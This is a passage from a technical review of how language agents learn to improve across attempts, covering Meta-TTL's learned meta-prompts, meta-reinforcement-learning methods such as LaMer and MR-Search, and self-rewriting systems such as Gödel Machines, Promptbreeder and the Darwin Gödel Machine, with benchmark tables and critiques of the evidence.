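| Standard deviation among candidates | 0.108 | 0.013 | 0.019 | – |
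| Normalised score of A | +2.12 | −1.04 | +0.10 | +0.40 |
| Normalised score of B | +1.13 | +1.27 | +0.48 | +0.96 |

A has the higher plain average only because of Detective. B does better on the other two games, but W-AUC varies so little there that the plain average barely registers it. To normalise a score $s_h$ on task $h$, Lou and colleagues subtracted the mean $\mu_h$ of the candidates' scores on that task and divided by their standard deviation $\sigma_h$:

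$$z_h = \frac{s_h - \mu_h}{\sigma_h}$$

On this scale, A's lead on Detective is one standard deviation and B's lead on Zork 1 is more than two, so B wins.

The earlier version used this calculation once, after training, to pick a winner. The current version normalises scores in every round against a growing history of scores on each validation task, then averages the results into a balanced improvement score, which the outer loop uses to compare the two meta-prompts. Both share the same history, so if the normalisation takes the form above, the mean cancels out and the difference between them on a task is their difference in W-AUC divided by $\sigma_h$. A gain therefore counts for more on a task where scores vary little, but chance differences on that task are magnified too. At the start of training, the history is also too short to give a reliable $\sigma_h$.

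The earlier outer loop stored the best score that any meta-prompt had achieved on each task, so one lucky session could keep a mediocre meta-prompt in place for many rounds. The current version reduces this problem by rerunning the current meta-prompt for each comparison with a challenger.

### What the learned instructions contain

Lou and colleagues find three strategies in the meta-prompts that the current outer loop produced. One, which they call meta-level credit assignment, is to work out whether the advice or the task agent was at fault. Under the rules in the customer-service meta-prompt, the meta agent should shorten advice that the task agent ignored and make it more prominent. If the task agent followed the advice and still failed, the meta agent should change its theory of the problem instead of adding detail. It should credit advice only if the task agent followed it and the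 relevant result improved.

Reflexion's note in the lamp game failed this last test because its diagnosis did not contribute to the win. A meta agent that compared the note with the winning attempt could have dropped the false diagnosis and kept the remark about desk 1.

Verified knowledge retention means keeping what the environment has confirmed and labelling everything else as a guess. In one session on a shopping website, an agent had to add up a customer's spending for November 2022, with a 20% discount on any cash order over $200. On its first attempt, the agent gave the discounted price of one order and left out two others on the same page. The next prompt told it to collect all the orders and listed the three amounts from the record. On the second attempt, some clicks worked but produced error messages, and the agent repeated them until it ran out of actions. The meta agent then wrote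 out the whole calculation, and on the third attempt the agent submitted the right answer, $359.55.

By the end, the meta agent had in effect solved this task itself, and the task agent only had to check and submit the answer. That is useful when an agent faces the same task again, but the sum doesn't help with the next customer's task. The meta-prompt does carry over, including its instruction to keep verified facts from failed attempts.

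The third strategy, bounded exploration, limits how much the agent tries at once. Balances, a text adventure that the outer loop never used, illustrates this. The player collects spells, and an attempt ends after 50 commands. The agent scored 10 points on its first attempt. The meta agent's next prompt started with the two commands that had earned those points and added one experiment, casting a spell on a nearby horse to give it wings. The horse then carried the agent over a chasm to a cave, which earned 5 more points.

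The cave held a pair of scales with coins on it, and taking the coins trapped the agent. The meta agent wrongly suggested adding a silver coin to one side, then suggested a spell, which the game also rejected. Because the agent had followed the suggestion exactly, the meta agent dropped the spell and went back to the record of what had made the scales tip. From this it correctly inferred that the silver coin should replace a bronze one. The six attempts scored 10, 15, 15, 15, 20 and 25. The wrong guesses did not lower the score because every prompt began with the commands known to work.

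Lou and colleagues picked these sessions to illustrate the strategies, so they can't show how often the strategies work. However, a separate training run with GLM-5.3-Flash as the meta agent led to a meta-prompt with similar rules, such as limiting each attempt to one main experiment with at most one simple fallback.

### Results on held-out tasks

The main experiments use Gemini-3-Flash as the task agent and GPT-5 as the meta agent. Each of the three benchmarks has its own meta-prompt and its own split into training and held-out domains:

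- Jericho is a collection of text adventures. The outer loop trains on Detective, Zork 1 and Temple, and the held-out games are Balances, Library and Zork 3. A session has six attempts.
- WebArena-Lite consists of tasks on websites. The training sites are a shop, a map and GitLab, where programmers share code. The held-out sites are a Reddit-style forum and the shop's administration pages.
- τ²-bench puts the agent in customer service, with a simulated customer and a database. The outer loop trains on airline and retail tasks and holds out telecom. A session has three attempts.

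Lou and colleagues average five runs on Jericho and three on WebArena-Lite, and they don't state the number for τ²-bench. The table gives W-AUC on the held-out domains, including results with GLM-5.3-Flash in place of GPT-5:

| Held-out domain | Meta agent | Meta-TTL | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jericho games | GPT-5 | 0.414 | 0.325 |
| WebArena-Lite sites | GPT-5 | 0.766 | 0.728 |
| τ²-bench telecom | GPT-5 | 0.583 | 0.525 |
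| Jericho games | GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.371 | 0.323 |
| WebArena-Lite sites | GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.820 | 0.767 |

Meta-TTL is ahead in every row, by 27% on Jericho with GPT-5 but by only 5% to 15% elsewhere. With three to five runs and only a few held-out domains, the smaller margins are weak evidence individually, but they are more persuasive together because they all favor Meta-TTL.

EvoTest (He et al., 2025) was the strongest baseline on Jericho in the GLM-5.3-Flash tests. It revises the whole agent configuration between attempts, following rules designed by people, and learns nothing across tasks. On the held-out games, a meta agent with a generic prompt scored 0.274, EvoTest scored 0.323, and Meta-TTL scored 0.371. EvoTest's hand-written procedure thus achieved about half of Meta-TTL's gain over the generic prompt.

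Meta-TTL's margin over EvoTest also depends on how the attempts are weighted. In those tests, the unweighted average across attempts was almost the same, at 0.343 for Meta-TTL and 0.334 for EvoTest. Meta-TTL's lead on W-AUC comes from doing better on later attempts. Improving later attempts is the purpose of an improvement procedure, but W-AUC is also the measure that Meta-TTL's outer loop optimises. Someone who cared equally about every attempt would have little reason to choose Meta-TTL over EvoTest on these games.

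Each held-out domain comes from the same benchmark as its training domains. A new text adventure has the same kind of commands, the same 50-step limit and the same display of points, so it is closer to an unseen task than to an unseen domain. Telecom is further from airline bookings, but both require an agent to follow a written policy, look up records and get the customer's approval. No experiment in the main text or appendices tests a meta-prompt on a different benchmark from the one it was learned on, so it is unknown whether the text-adventure instructions would help on a website.

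Meta-TTL also depends on feedback during the test. On Jericho the meta agent sees the points for every command. On WebArena-Lite it learns whether the answer was correct, with a short reason, and on τ²-bench it sees which checks passed. An agent at a real help desk would rarely get such feedback, or a chance to repeat the conversation with the same customer.

### Does a strong model need the instructions?

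Shinn and colleagues expected reflection to improve as base models did, and Lou and colleagues disagreed. The earlier version has some evidence on this from the three held-out games. A generic meta-prompt scored a W-AUC of 0.23 with each of three meta agents, GPT-5, GLM-5 and Gemini-3-Flash, so the choice of meta agent made no visible difference. Reflexion scored 0.25, and an agent that never changed its prompt scored 0.17. Learned meta-prompts raised the scores of the three meta agents to 0.28, 0.26 and 0.27 respectively.

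These results favour Lou and colleagues, but not decisively. The generic meta-prompt was a single sentence, and an experienced person might have written much of the advice the outer loop discovered, such as testing one idea at a time, at the start. The experiments don't include a carefully human-written meta-prompt, so they can't separate the benefit of searching for instructions from the benefit of having detailed ones.

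### Other ways to run the outer loop

The meta-prompt is a text, so any method for optimising prompts could search for it. *GEPA* (2025), short for Genetic-Pareto, is one such method. It runs a system on some examples, has a language model reflect in writing on the records, and tests the prompt changes that the model proposes. It also combines lessons from a Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on every example. This keeps prompts that do unusually well on one example but poorly on average.

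GEPA ordinarily searches for a better configuration, because it scores a prompt by how well the system does the task. Lou and colleagues made it an outer loop by having it optimise the meta-prompt. They compared it on Jericho with their own outer loop and with reinforcement learning, which trains the meta agent's weights instead of rewriting its prompt. The meta agent was Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The scores on the held-out games were:

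| Outer loop | W-AUC |
|---|---|
| Meta-TTL | 0.232 |
| GEPA | 0.198 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.174 |
| No training | 0.168 |

Meta-TTL needed 350 rollouts, or complete attempts, while reinforcement learning used 1,920 for almost no gain. However, 1,920 is a small number for reinforcement learning, and the comparison in *GEPA* allowed it 24,000. The result therefore supports Meta-TTL where attempts are scarce, but doesn't show that it would stay ahead if reinforcement learning had more rollouts.

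Lou and colleagues attribute GEPA's lower score to task-specific facts in its prompts. The meta-prompt that GEPA produced for Jericho fits this explanation. It begins with sensible general rules, but a long section then covers Detective, listing the rooms that kill the player, the exact words for shooting a man with a pistol, and a route worth 330 of the 360 points. None of this helps in Balances. The earlier test in which they deleted such facts also supports their explanation. But GEPA and Meta-TTL differ in how they select candidates too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the facts.

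Lou and colleagues don't give the number of runs for this comparison either, and its outcome has changed between versions. In the earlier version, the untrained meta agent scored 0.188 on the same three held-out games, reinforcement learning 0.183 and Meta-TTL 0.189, so neither kind of training had helped. The new outer loop may well explain the improvement, since it removes the facts that had done harm, but repeated runs are needed to confirm a gap of 0.034 over GEPA on three games.

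### Optimising the task agent instead

In the earlier version, Lou and colleagues also used GEPA in its ordinary role, to optimise the task agent's own prompt with the same number of training attempts. This compares searching for a configuration with searching for an improvement procedure. The optimised prompt stayed fixed throughout each test session, while Meta-TTL's meta agent kept revising its prompts. Meta-TTL had the higher W-AUC on 10 of the 11 games and websites. It averaged 0.28 against 0.24 for the optimised prompt on the held-out games, and 0.33 against 0.29 on the held-out websites.

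The comparison somewhat favours Meta-TTL, because the agent with the optimised starting prompt could not learn from its mistakes during the test. A fairer baseline would combine that prompt with a generic reflection loop, much as MAML combines learned starting weights with gradient descent.

Lou and colleagues tested a form of MAML in the earlier version, along with two methods that retrain the task agent's weights between attempts. They switched to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as both task agent and meta agent, and reused the meta-prompt from the main experiments. On the held-out games, the unchanging agent averaged 0.094, the MAML variant 0.157 and Meta-TTL 0.190. Results varied widely by game. The MAML variant scored 0.405 on Zork 3 but 0 on Library, where Meta-TTL scored 0.233.

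A much weaker model than those in the main experiments could therefore use the meta-prompt. Learned weights would be harder to transfer, since they fit only the network they were trained in. But the test did not include a Qwen3-8B meta agent with a generic prompt, so some of the gain may come from having any meta agent at all.

### What the training costs

Meta-training costs between 30 and 70 dollars per benchmark. Most of the work is validation. With three validation games and six attempts per session, each round uses one session to produce a proposal and six to compare it with the current meta-prompt, for a total of 42 attempts. At that rate, 350 attempts are enough for about eight rounds. In the earlier version, 26 rounds on Jericho took about 27 hours.

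Researchers need to produce the meta-prompt only once per benchmark and can then use it on any number of tasks, but every session needs a call to the meta agent after each attempt except the last. In the tests with Qwen3-8B, Lou and colleagues report that a Meta-TTL session took about 20 minutes. Retraining the weights during the test took one to two hours on two high-end graphics processors, and the MAML variant needed about six hours of meta-training beforehand.

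## How can an improvement procedure be trained into a model's weights?

Meta-TTL's outer loop stores what it learns in a prompt. An outer loop can instead train the weights of the model that explores and reflects. Researchers let the model attempt each of many tasks several times, then use reinforcement learning to make the behaviour that led to good later attempts more likely. Here $\phi$ is a set of weights, which stay fixed after training. The agent then adapts to a new task only through the text in its context, as it does with Reflexion.

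In reinforcement learning, the model samples several responses to the same situation, and the training program compares each response's reward with a baseline, such as the group's average. Researchers call the difference the advantage. The program adjusts the weights to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The designer has to decide what earns reward, including how much credit a failed attempt should get for helping a later one.

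### LaMer: credit for useful failures

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang et al., 2025) introduced LaMer, short for LLM Agent with Meta-RL. The agent gets up to three attempts at a task, always from the same starting state, and stops once it succeeds. After a failed attempt, the same model writes a reflection with a plan for the next one. The record of the failed attempt and the reflection both go into the model's context.

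A move at step $t$ of attempt $n$ earns the reward that follows it in that attempt, plus a discounted share of the reward from later attempts:

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma^{\,m-n} g_0^{(m)}$$

Attempts are numbered from 0, $N$ is the number of attempts, $g_t^{(n)}$ is the reward from step $t$ to the end of attempt $n$, and $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Jiang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.6 and give 10 points for success and none for failure. If an agent fails twice and then succeeds, the moves in the third attempt earn 10 points, those in the second earn 6 and those in the first earn 3.6, ignoring a further discount within each attempt. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats attempts separately, so the two failures would earn nothing, even if the agent learned from them. LaMer also trains the reflections, using the reward from the next attempt.

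This reward favours early success rather than improvement itself, since an agent that wins immediately earns the full 10 for its first moves. With a larger $\gamma$, an agent loses less reward by using an attempt to gather information. The best value of $\gamma$ varied by task.

Jiang and colleagues tested LaMer in four environments, with Qwen3-4B as the base model. In Sokoban, the agent pushes two boxes onto targets on a small board that it can see in full. In MineSweeper, it opens the safe cells of a board with three hidden mines. Webshop is a simulated shop in which the agent has to buy a product that fits a description, and ALFWorld is the collection of household text games that includes the lamp game. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one attempt and within three. GiGPO was the strongest of the ordinary reinforcement-learning methods:

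| Method | Sokoban, one | Sokoban, three | MineSweeper, one | MineSweeper, three | Webshop, one | Webshop, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion, no training | 6.4 | 12.1 | 5.5 | 9.8 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| GiGPO | 41.6 | 44.1 | 52.0 | 55.1 | 73.4 | 75.2 |
| GiGPO with memory | – | 47.9 | – | 60.4 | – | 74.0 |
| LaMer | 42.4 | 55.9 | 44.1 | 74.4 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

Within three attempts, LaMer led GiGPO by 12 points on Sokoban, 19 on MineSweeper and 14 on Webshop. (The paper's abstract swaps the last two figures.) But GiGPO had no access to its earlier attempts. When Jiang and colleagues gave it the same kind of memory, LaMer's lead became 8, 14 and 15 points. This comparison is fairer because it tests a trained improvement procedure against a well-trained agent with an ordinary reflection loop. An agent with only one attempt would do better with GiGPO on MineSweeper and Webshop.

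Some of the gain over three attempts may not come from learning from mistakes. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the agent's play more uniform, so a second attempt often repeated the first. LaMer preserved more variety, and three varied attempts will succeed more often than three similar ones even if the agent ignores its reflections. Running the LaMer model with an empty memory would measure this effect, but Jiang and colleagues compared only memories that contained records, reflections or both. The reflections do seem to matter, since LaMer solved 56.4% of Sokoban tasks with reflections alone and 34.8% with records alone. On Webshop the difference was only 3.5 points.

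Jiang and colleagues repeated the training with Llama3.1-8B, a model from another family. On Sokoban, LaMer solved 17.6% of tasks at the first attempt and 20.3% within three, while GiGPO went from 5.9% to 6.3%. LaMer already had most of its lead at the first attempt, so the training here improved its initial play much more than its ability to learn across attempts. On MineSweeper, LaMer's success rate rose from 47.7% to 65.6% over the three attempts, which is much clearer evidence of adaptation.

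Jiang and colleagues also tested harder tasks, adding boxes to Sokoban and mines to MineSweeper without retraining. LaMer stayed ahead of ordinary reinforcement learning at every difficulty level. It led by 10 points on the hardest Sokoban boards, but its MineSweeper lead fell from 19 points at the training difficulty to 5 on the hardest boards.

Jiang and colleagues tested LaMer on unseen tasks in ALFWorld, training on four kinds of household chore and holding out two. LaMer solved 81.0% of the tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning, and 50.2% of those that involved moving two objects, compared with 36.0%. Its average lead was larger on these two chores than on the four it was trained on. However, cooling something in a fridge is much like heating it in a microwave, which was among the training chores, and all the chores used similar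 rooms and commands. The experiment therefore tests transfer between similar kinds of task, and Jiang and colleagues describe generalist agents for completely novel environments as a possibility for later work.

### MR-Search: reflection without a verdict

LaMer's agent knows when it has failed because the environment reports it. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent, MR-Search, for a setting without such reports. MR-Search answers factual questions by searching Wikipedia. After each answer, it receives a fixed prompt to reflect, search for more information and answer again. It is never told whether an answer was right, so it has to judge from the evidence whether to change its answer.

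In one example, the agent had to find the year a government department in Victoria, Australia, was founded. It first answered 2015, the year a later department took over some of the work. After reflecting, it searched for a merger mentioned in the question and gave the correct answer, 2002. It kept that answer after a third round of searching.

During training, each answer earns 1 if it matches the correct answer exactly and 0 otherwise. The model works through each question in $G = 5$ separate runs. If $r_{i,n}$ is the reward for answer $n$ in run $i$, the program subtracts the average reward of the other runs at the same point, then adds up the results from that point on:

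$$\tilde r_{i,n} = r_{i,n} - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_{j,n}, \qquad A_{i,n} = \sum_{n' \ge n} \gamma^{\,n'-n}\, \tilde r_{i,n'}$$

The advantage $A_{i,n}$ applies to everything the model wrote in that round, and $\gamma$ is 1 by default. Suppose a run's three answers are wrong, right and right, and that one, one and two of the other four runs are right in those rounds. Subtracting the other runs' average score from this run's score in each round gives differences of −0.25, 0.75 and 0.5, so the advantages are 1.0, 1.25 and 0.5. Training therefore makes the first round's searches more likely even though its answer was wrong, because the later answers scored above the other runs' average.

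With $\gamma = 0$, the first round would have an advantage of −0.25. Xiao and colleagues trained a version this way, and its accuracy averaged 43.8% over seven sets of questions, compared with 46.0% for the full method and 43.5% for Search-R1, which learns from single attempts. Without credit for later answers, nearly all of the gain over ordinary training disappeared. But the margins are small, and the main results give 42.1% for Search-R1 with the same base model, so differences of about a point mean little.

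The main results were for the third answer. MR-Search beat Search-R1 by 3.9 points with a 7-billion-parameter model and by 6.7 with a 3-billion-parameter one. It beat StepResearch, which adds rewards for intermediate steps, by 2.6 and 3.4 points. Giving Search-R1 extra rounds of reflection helped only slightly. Xiao and colleagues trained on two of the seven datasets, and with the larger model the average lead over Search-R1 was about the same on the other five. All seven use the same Wikipedia search, so the other five are unseen tasks in a familiar domain.

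Papers differ on whether early attempts should be rewarded. LaMer and MR-Search reward success on any attempt, while *MAGE* (2026), which trains agents to adapt to opponents in games, bases its reward on the final episode. When Xiao and colleagues removed the reward for the first two of four attempts, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 43.2% on ASearcher, a set of questions that need long searches, but fell on the other seven question sets. Rewarding early attempts may therefore be useful when one attempt can often gather enough information, but distracting when it can't.

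### Learning to Self-Evolve: one edit at a time

*Learning to Self-Evolve* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to edit another model's prompt. The system works through small batches of different problems in one area, such as questions about a particular database. After one model answers a batch, the editor model receives those answers alongside the correct ones and rewrites the prompt for the next batch.

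The aim is high performance over many rounds of editing, but training on whole series would be slow and would make it hard to tell which edit had helped. Chen and colleagues train on single edits instead. If $c_0$ is the prompt before the edit, $c_1$ is the prompt after it, and $\bar R$ is the average score on a fixed set of held-out problems, the reward is

$$r = \bar R(c_1) - \bar R(c_0)$$

An edit that raises accuracy from 30% to 60% earns a reward of 0.3, and one that lowers it from 80% to 70% earns −0.1. A reward based only on the final score would be higher for the second edit.

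That example is less decisive than it looks because GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, compares edits of the same prompt with one another. These edits all share a starting score, so subtracting it doesn't change the comparison, as Chen and colleagues show. Their method drops the group comparison and uses the starting score as the baseline. If four edits raise a score of 30% to 58%, 60%, 60% and 62%, GRPO discourages the first and encourages the last, while their method encourages all four. On BIRD, a test of turning questions into database queries, the version with the starting-score baseline reached 67.3%, the GRPO version 63.0%, and an untrained editor 62.2%.

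A single-step reward doesn't count the later gains that an edit makes possible. Suppose one edit adds a useful rule and raises the score by 3 points. Another adds an instruction for the answering model to show its assumptions, which lowers the score by a point now but lets the editor find a serious misunderstanding in the next round. The first edit gets the higher reward. The editor also gets no practice in deciding when to abandon a line of revision. Chen and colleagues partly make up for this by training on prompts from many stages of earlier editing runs, so the editor is at least trained on the kinds of prompts that its own edits will produce.

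A search rule designed by people keeps every prompt in a tree and chooses which to edit next by the prompt's score plus a bonus for having had few revisions. If an edit makes a prompt worse, the search can return to an earlier one. Without the tree, an untrained editor working on a database of card games lowered accuracy from 56% to below 30%, and accuracy never recovered.

Chen and colleagues' single-step method works without credit for later attempts, but MR-Search lost most of its advantage without it. This may be because Chen and colleagues can test an edit on dozens of problems straight away, whereas the value of a failed search may show only in the next answer. Long series of tasks also seem to need finer credit. *Connect the Dots* (2026), which trains agents to keep learning across such series, found in early experiments that coarse credit assignment didn't work on one of its games,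 while a finer-grained version did.

Both the editor and the answering model were Qwen3-4B in the main experiments. The table gives average accuracy with different editors or methods, over five databases for BIRD and ten academic subjects for MMLU-Redux:

| Editor or method | BIRD | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|
| No editing | 57.2 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 62.2 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5, untrained | 65.2 | 72.5 |
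| GEPA | 62.8 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 67.3 | 73.3 |

Each figure is the best result from 25 rounds on the same 50 held-out problems per area that guided the search. Taking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result, so the gains over the unedited prompt are probably too large. The comparison among editors is fairer because they were all scored this way, but the small differences on MMLU-Redux could easily be due to chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that editing helps less on MMLU-Redux because its questions have less in common with each other than questions about a single database do.

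The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models reflect better without training. In Meta-TTL's earlier tests, the choice of meta agent made no visible difference under a generic prompt. On BIRD, however, replacing the untrained Qwen3-4B editor with GPT-5 added 3 points. An editor that sees correct database queries can use its knowledge of databases, while a text game may offer fewer chances to use prior knowledge. Training also helped on BIRD, adding 5 points to the small model.

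### Exploring before there is a task

All these agents begin to learn once they have a task. In *Training LLM Agents for Spontaneous, Reward-Free Self-Evolution via World Knowledge Exploration*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained agents to study a website before they receive a task. The agent explores the site and writes a document describing its contents. An agent later answers questions with that document in its context.

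In training, the reward for a document $\mathcal{K}$ about a site $E$ is the gain in success on a set of questions $\mathcal{T}_E$ with known answers:

$$R(\mathcal{K}) = \text{Success}(\mathcal{T}_E \mid \mathcal{K}) - \text{Success}(\mathcal{T}_E \mid \emptyset)$$

The last term is the success rate with no document. The training set had 600 questions on 20 websites. To score one document, another agent has to answer a whole set of questions. This takes a lot of computation, so Zhang and colleagues didn't use standard online reinforcement learning. They first trained the model to imitate successful explorations by Gemini-2.5-Pro, a stronger model. Then the model produced several documents of its own, and they trained it further on the explorations that produced the best ones. They repeated this second stage once.

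On a new site, the trained agent needs no reward, questions or correct answers to write its document. However, it starts from a map of the site instead of the home page. Zhang and colleagues built a program that makes this map by ranking the site's pages by their links and grouping them by address, so their description of the method as free of human workflows is too strong.

With Qwen3-30B, accuracy on the WebWalker benchmark was 22.0% without a document and 19.5% with one written by the untrained model. It rose to 38.2% after imitation training and 40.9% after the further training. Most of the gain came from copying a stronger model, although the final documents were more useful than Gemini's own (29.9%). Across two base models and two benchmarks, the trained agents gained 16 to 21 points. Zhang and colleagues had removed questions that the base models could answer from memory, which leaves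 more room for a document to help.

One question was how many days separated two dates on a conference website. Without a document, the agent found one date, guessed the other from what conferences usually do, and answered 190. With the document, it identified which date was missing, searched for it, and correctly answered 96.

The documents also reduced the average number of steps per WebWalker question from 24.3 to 20.1. Gemini's training explorations averaged 375 steps, so an exploration of that length would save as many steps as it took after about 90 questions on the same site. The gain in accuracy could justify the exploration much sooner.

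### Trained weights compared with written instructions

Training weights takes far more attempts than optimising a written prompt. For Sokoban and MineSweeper, LaMer used batches of 16 tasks with up to 24 attempts each, for 300 epochs. If an epoch is one batch, that is up to 115,200 attempts, over 300 times as many as Meta-TTL's outer loop used in its comparison with reinforcement learning. In that comparison, Lou and colleagues gave reinforcement learning about a sixtieth as many attempts as LaMer used, on different games, which helps explain why they found almost no benefit from it. *GEPA* reports better results from optimising written prompts than from GRPO, with up to 35 times fewer attempts, though its prompts were for doing tasks rather than for improving at them. LaMer's training also took about twice as long as ordinary reinforcement learning on the same number of attempts, because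 each attempt can start only after the previous one ends.

A procedure trained into weights is also harder to inspect than one written in a prompt. Lou and colleagues could delete the lines about Detective from a meta-prompt and measure the effect, but nobody can identify the corresponding weights as easily. The reflections and website documents are readable, but they are products of the procedure, and a reflection can be useful even if its reasoning isn't correct. For example, one of LaMer's MineSweeper reflections recommends a cell because it is next to no opened cell, then says it is next to an opened cell marked 2. Training rewards a reflection when the next attempt succeeds, even if the reasoning is wrong.

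Unlike Meta-TTL's prompt, trained weights can't move to another base model, so Jiang and colleagues had to train Llama from the beginning. A separate editor is more portable because its weights can stay the same when the answering model changes. Pairing Chen and colleagues' editor with a specialised database model raised that model's accuracy from 57.7% to 64.4%. They didn't try an untrained editor with that model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from training. Zhang and colleagues' documents also helped other models, raising Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 18 points, but a document transfers only knowledge of one website, not the skill of exploring.

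The size of the base model may affect how much it gains from this training. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trained models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters across repeated attempts and tested them on unseen mazes and code-breaking puzzles. Success on the third attempt rose most with size, while success on the first rose little and sometimes fell. The results come from the checkpoints with the best third-attempt scores, so they probably overstate the improvement on fresh tasks.

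Weights can memorise far more training tasks than a short program can. Under Zelikman and colleagues' bound, a short program needs almost a million training tasks, while 4 billion 16-bit weights would need over 4 trillion. That is a worst case, and the supply of tasks matters at least as much as the room for memorising. MineSweeper places its mines at random, so remembering one board doesn't help on the next. Meta-TTL had only three training games, and even its written prompt stored answers. The greater risk with LaMer is that it learns a habit suited to small boards with few mines, which would be consistent with its shrinking lead on harder boards.

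Researchers can also change both the model's weights and its prompt. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) alternates six steps of reinforcement learning with a round of prompt optimisation by GEPA. *COEVO* (2026) compares edited prompts after a training step and uses the best one to collect attempts for the next step. It keeps the definition of reward fixed.

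## Can an agent rewrite the procedure that rewrites it?

The outer loop in Meta-TTL improves the meta agent's instructions, but Lou and colleagues wrote that loop and it never changes. They could add another loop to improve it, but then they would have to write that one, and so on without end. A system avoids this regress if its improvement procedure is part of the program it edits, because each change can then affect how it makes the next one. But a bad change to the procedure can make later changes worse, so it matters a lot how the system decides which changes to keep.

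### A proof before every rewrite

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed a theoretical machine that changes its own program only after proving that the change is worthwhile. Initially, one part of the program deals with the outside world, for instance by controlling a robot, and can use any ordinary learning method. The other part searches for such proofs.

The proof searcher reasons from axioms that come with the program. They describe how each instruction changes the state of the hardware, which inputs count as rewards, what the designers know about the environment, and the program's own initial code. They also define a utility function, typically the total reward $r$ that the machine can expect from the current time $t$ until the end of its life at time $T$:

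$$u = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

The searcher tries candidate rewrites, each paired with a candidate proof. It stops when it finds a valid proof that making the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the program unchanged. The machine then makes the rewrite, which can replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

This condition is strict because a machine that keeps its current program also keeps searching, and may find something better. Suppose the current program would earn 100 if it never changed, and a rewrite would earn 110. If continuing the search is worth 120, because a better rewrite is likely, the machine can't prove that the first rewrite is the better choice, so it waits. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms and resources. The machine can't get stuck at the end of a series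 of small improvements.

The machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it can't prove, so the machine would miss some useful rewrites even with unlimited computing power. A real machine would also miss rewrites whose proofs require more time or memory than it has.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to a language agent are beneficial. They give the example of a tool for running software tests, which may help an agent in one setup and confuse an agent in another, depending on the task and how the base model was trained.

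### Promptbreeder: evolving the prompts that change prompts

Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, used selection instead of proof. Their system has three kinds of prompt. A task-prompt $P$ tells the base model how to answer questions. A mutation-prompt $M$ tells it how to vary a task-prompt, for example by restating it without any of the original words. The hyper-mutation prompt $H$ tells it how to vary a mutation-prompt:

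$$P' = \text{LLM}(M + P), \qquad M' = \text{LLM}(H + M)$$

The plus sign joins two texts. The system changes both $P$, which is part of the agent configuration, and $M$, which is part of the improvement procedure. $H$, a short request to summarise and improve an instruction, stays fixed.

The population has 50 units, each usually with two task-prompts and one mutation-prompt. The system picks two units, scores them on 100 random training questions, and overwrites the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. It chooses each mutation at random from nine types. Two of these create a new mutation-prompt and immediately apply it to a task-prompt, so a bad mutation-prompt tends to produce a bad task-prompt, and its unit tends to lose the next contest. This selects mutation-prompts only loosely, because one can also survive by sharing a unit with a task-prompt that was already good.

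Google's PaLM 2-L answered 83.9% of the GSM8K mathematics problems correctly with the best evolved prompt. OPRO, a method with a single fixed mutation-prompt, reached 80.2%. The two methods differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of evolving the mutation-prompts.

Fernando and colleagues also removed the parts they call self-referential, and performance fell in nearly every case. But the most helpful part was the step that rewords the problem description to create the first task-prompts. This step makes the starting prompts more varied but doesn't change how the search improves them later, so the evidence that evolving mutation-prompts helps is weaker than the overall result suggests.

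Promptbreeder can change only the wording of its prompts, not the algorithm that calls them. Zelikman and colleagues' improver had more freedom because it was a program that could rewrite its own search method.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine: tests and an archive

The Darwin Gödel Machine also edits programs. It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a base model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each iteration, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. It then uses a fixed prompt to give a model the parent's code and the record of a task the parent attempted, and to have the model describe one general improvement as a request to a software engineer. The parent makes this change to its own code, creating a new agent.

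The system tests the new agent on coding tasks instead of requiring a proof. The agent first attempts 10 tasks and gets more only if it does well enough. Any agent that runs and can still edit code goes into the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Over 80 iterations, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The agents had learned to edit parts of a file instead of replacing the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. The gain on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search was 24 percentage points, compared with 16.5 on the full benchmark, so the search had evidently fitted those 50 tasks to some extent, but most of the gain carried over to the full benchmark.

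Zhang and colleagues compared this system with two restricted versions. In one, the initial agent made all the edits, and progress soon slowed. In the other, there was no archive and each new agent replaced the last, so one bad edit held back every later agent. An archive can help by keeping agents that a search would discard if it kept only improvements. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from iterations 4 and 56, had scored lower than their own parents. One SWE-bench run takes about two weeks, which limits how often anyone can repeat the comparison.

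### Why coding is a special case

A better improvement procedure affects only the scores of later agents, so credit for it is delayed. The Darwin Gödel Machine reduces this problem by testing its agents on coding tasks. The agents improve themselves by editing their own code, so an agent that scores well on these tasks should also be good at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues call this a key assumption of their method.

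The assumption fails in most other domains. Suppose the test were to predict which research papers a conference will accept. The search would favour agents that judge papers well, but those agents may be no better than others at changing their own code. The scores would then be a poor guide to which agents make good parents.

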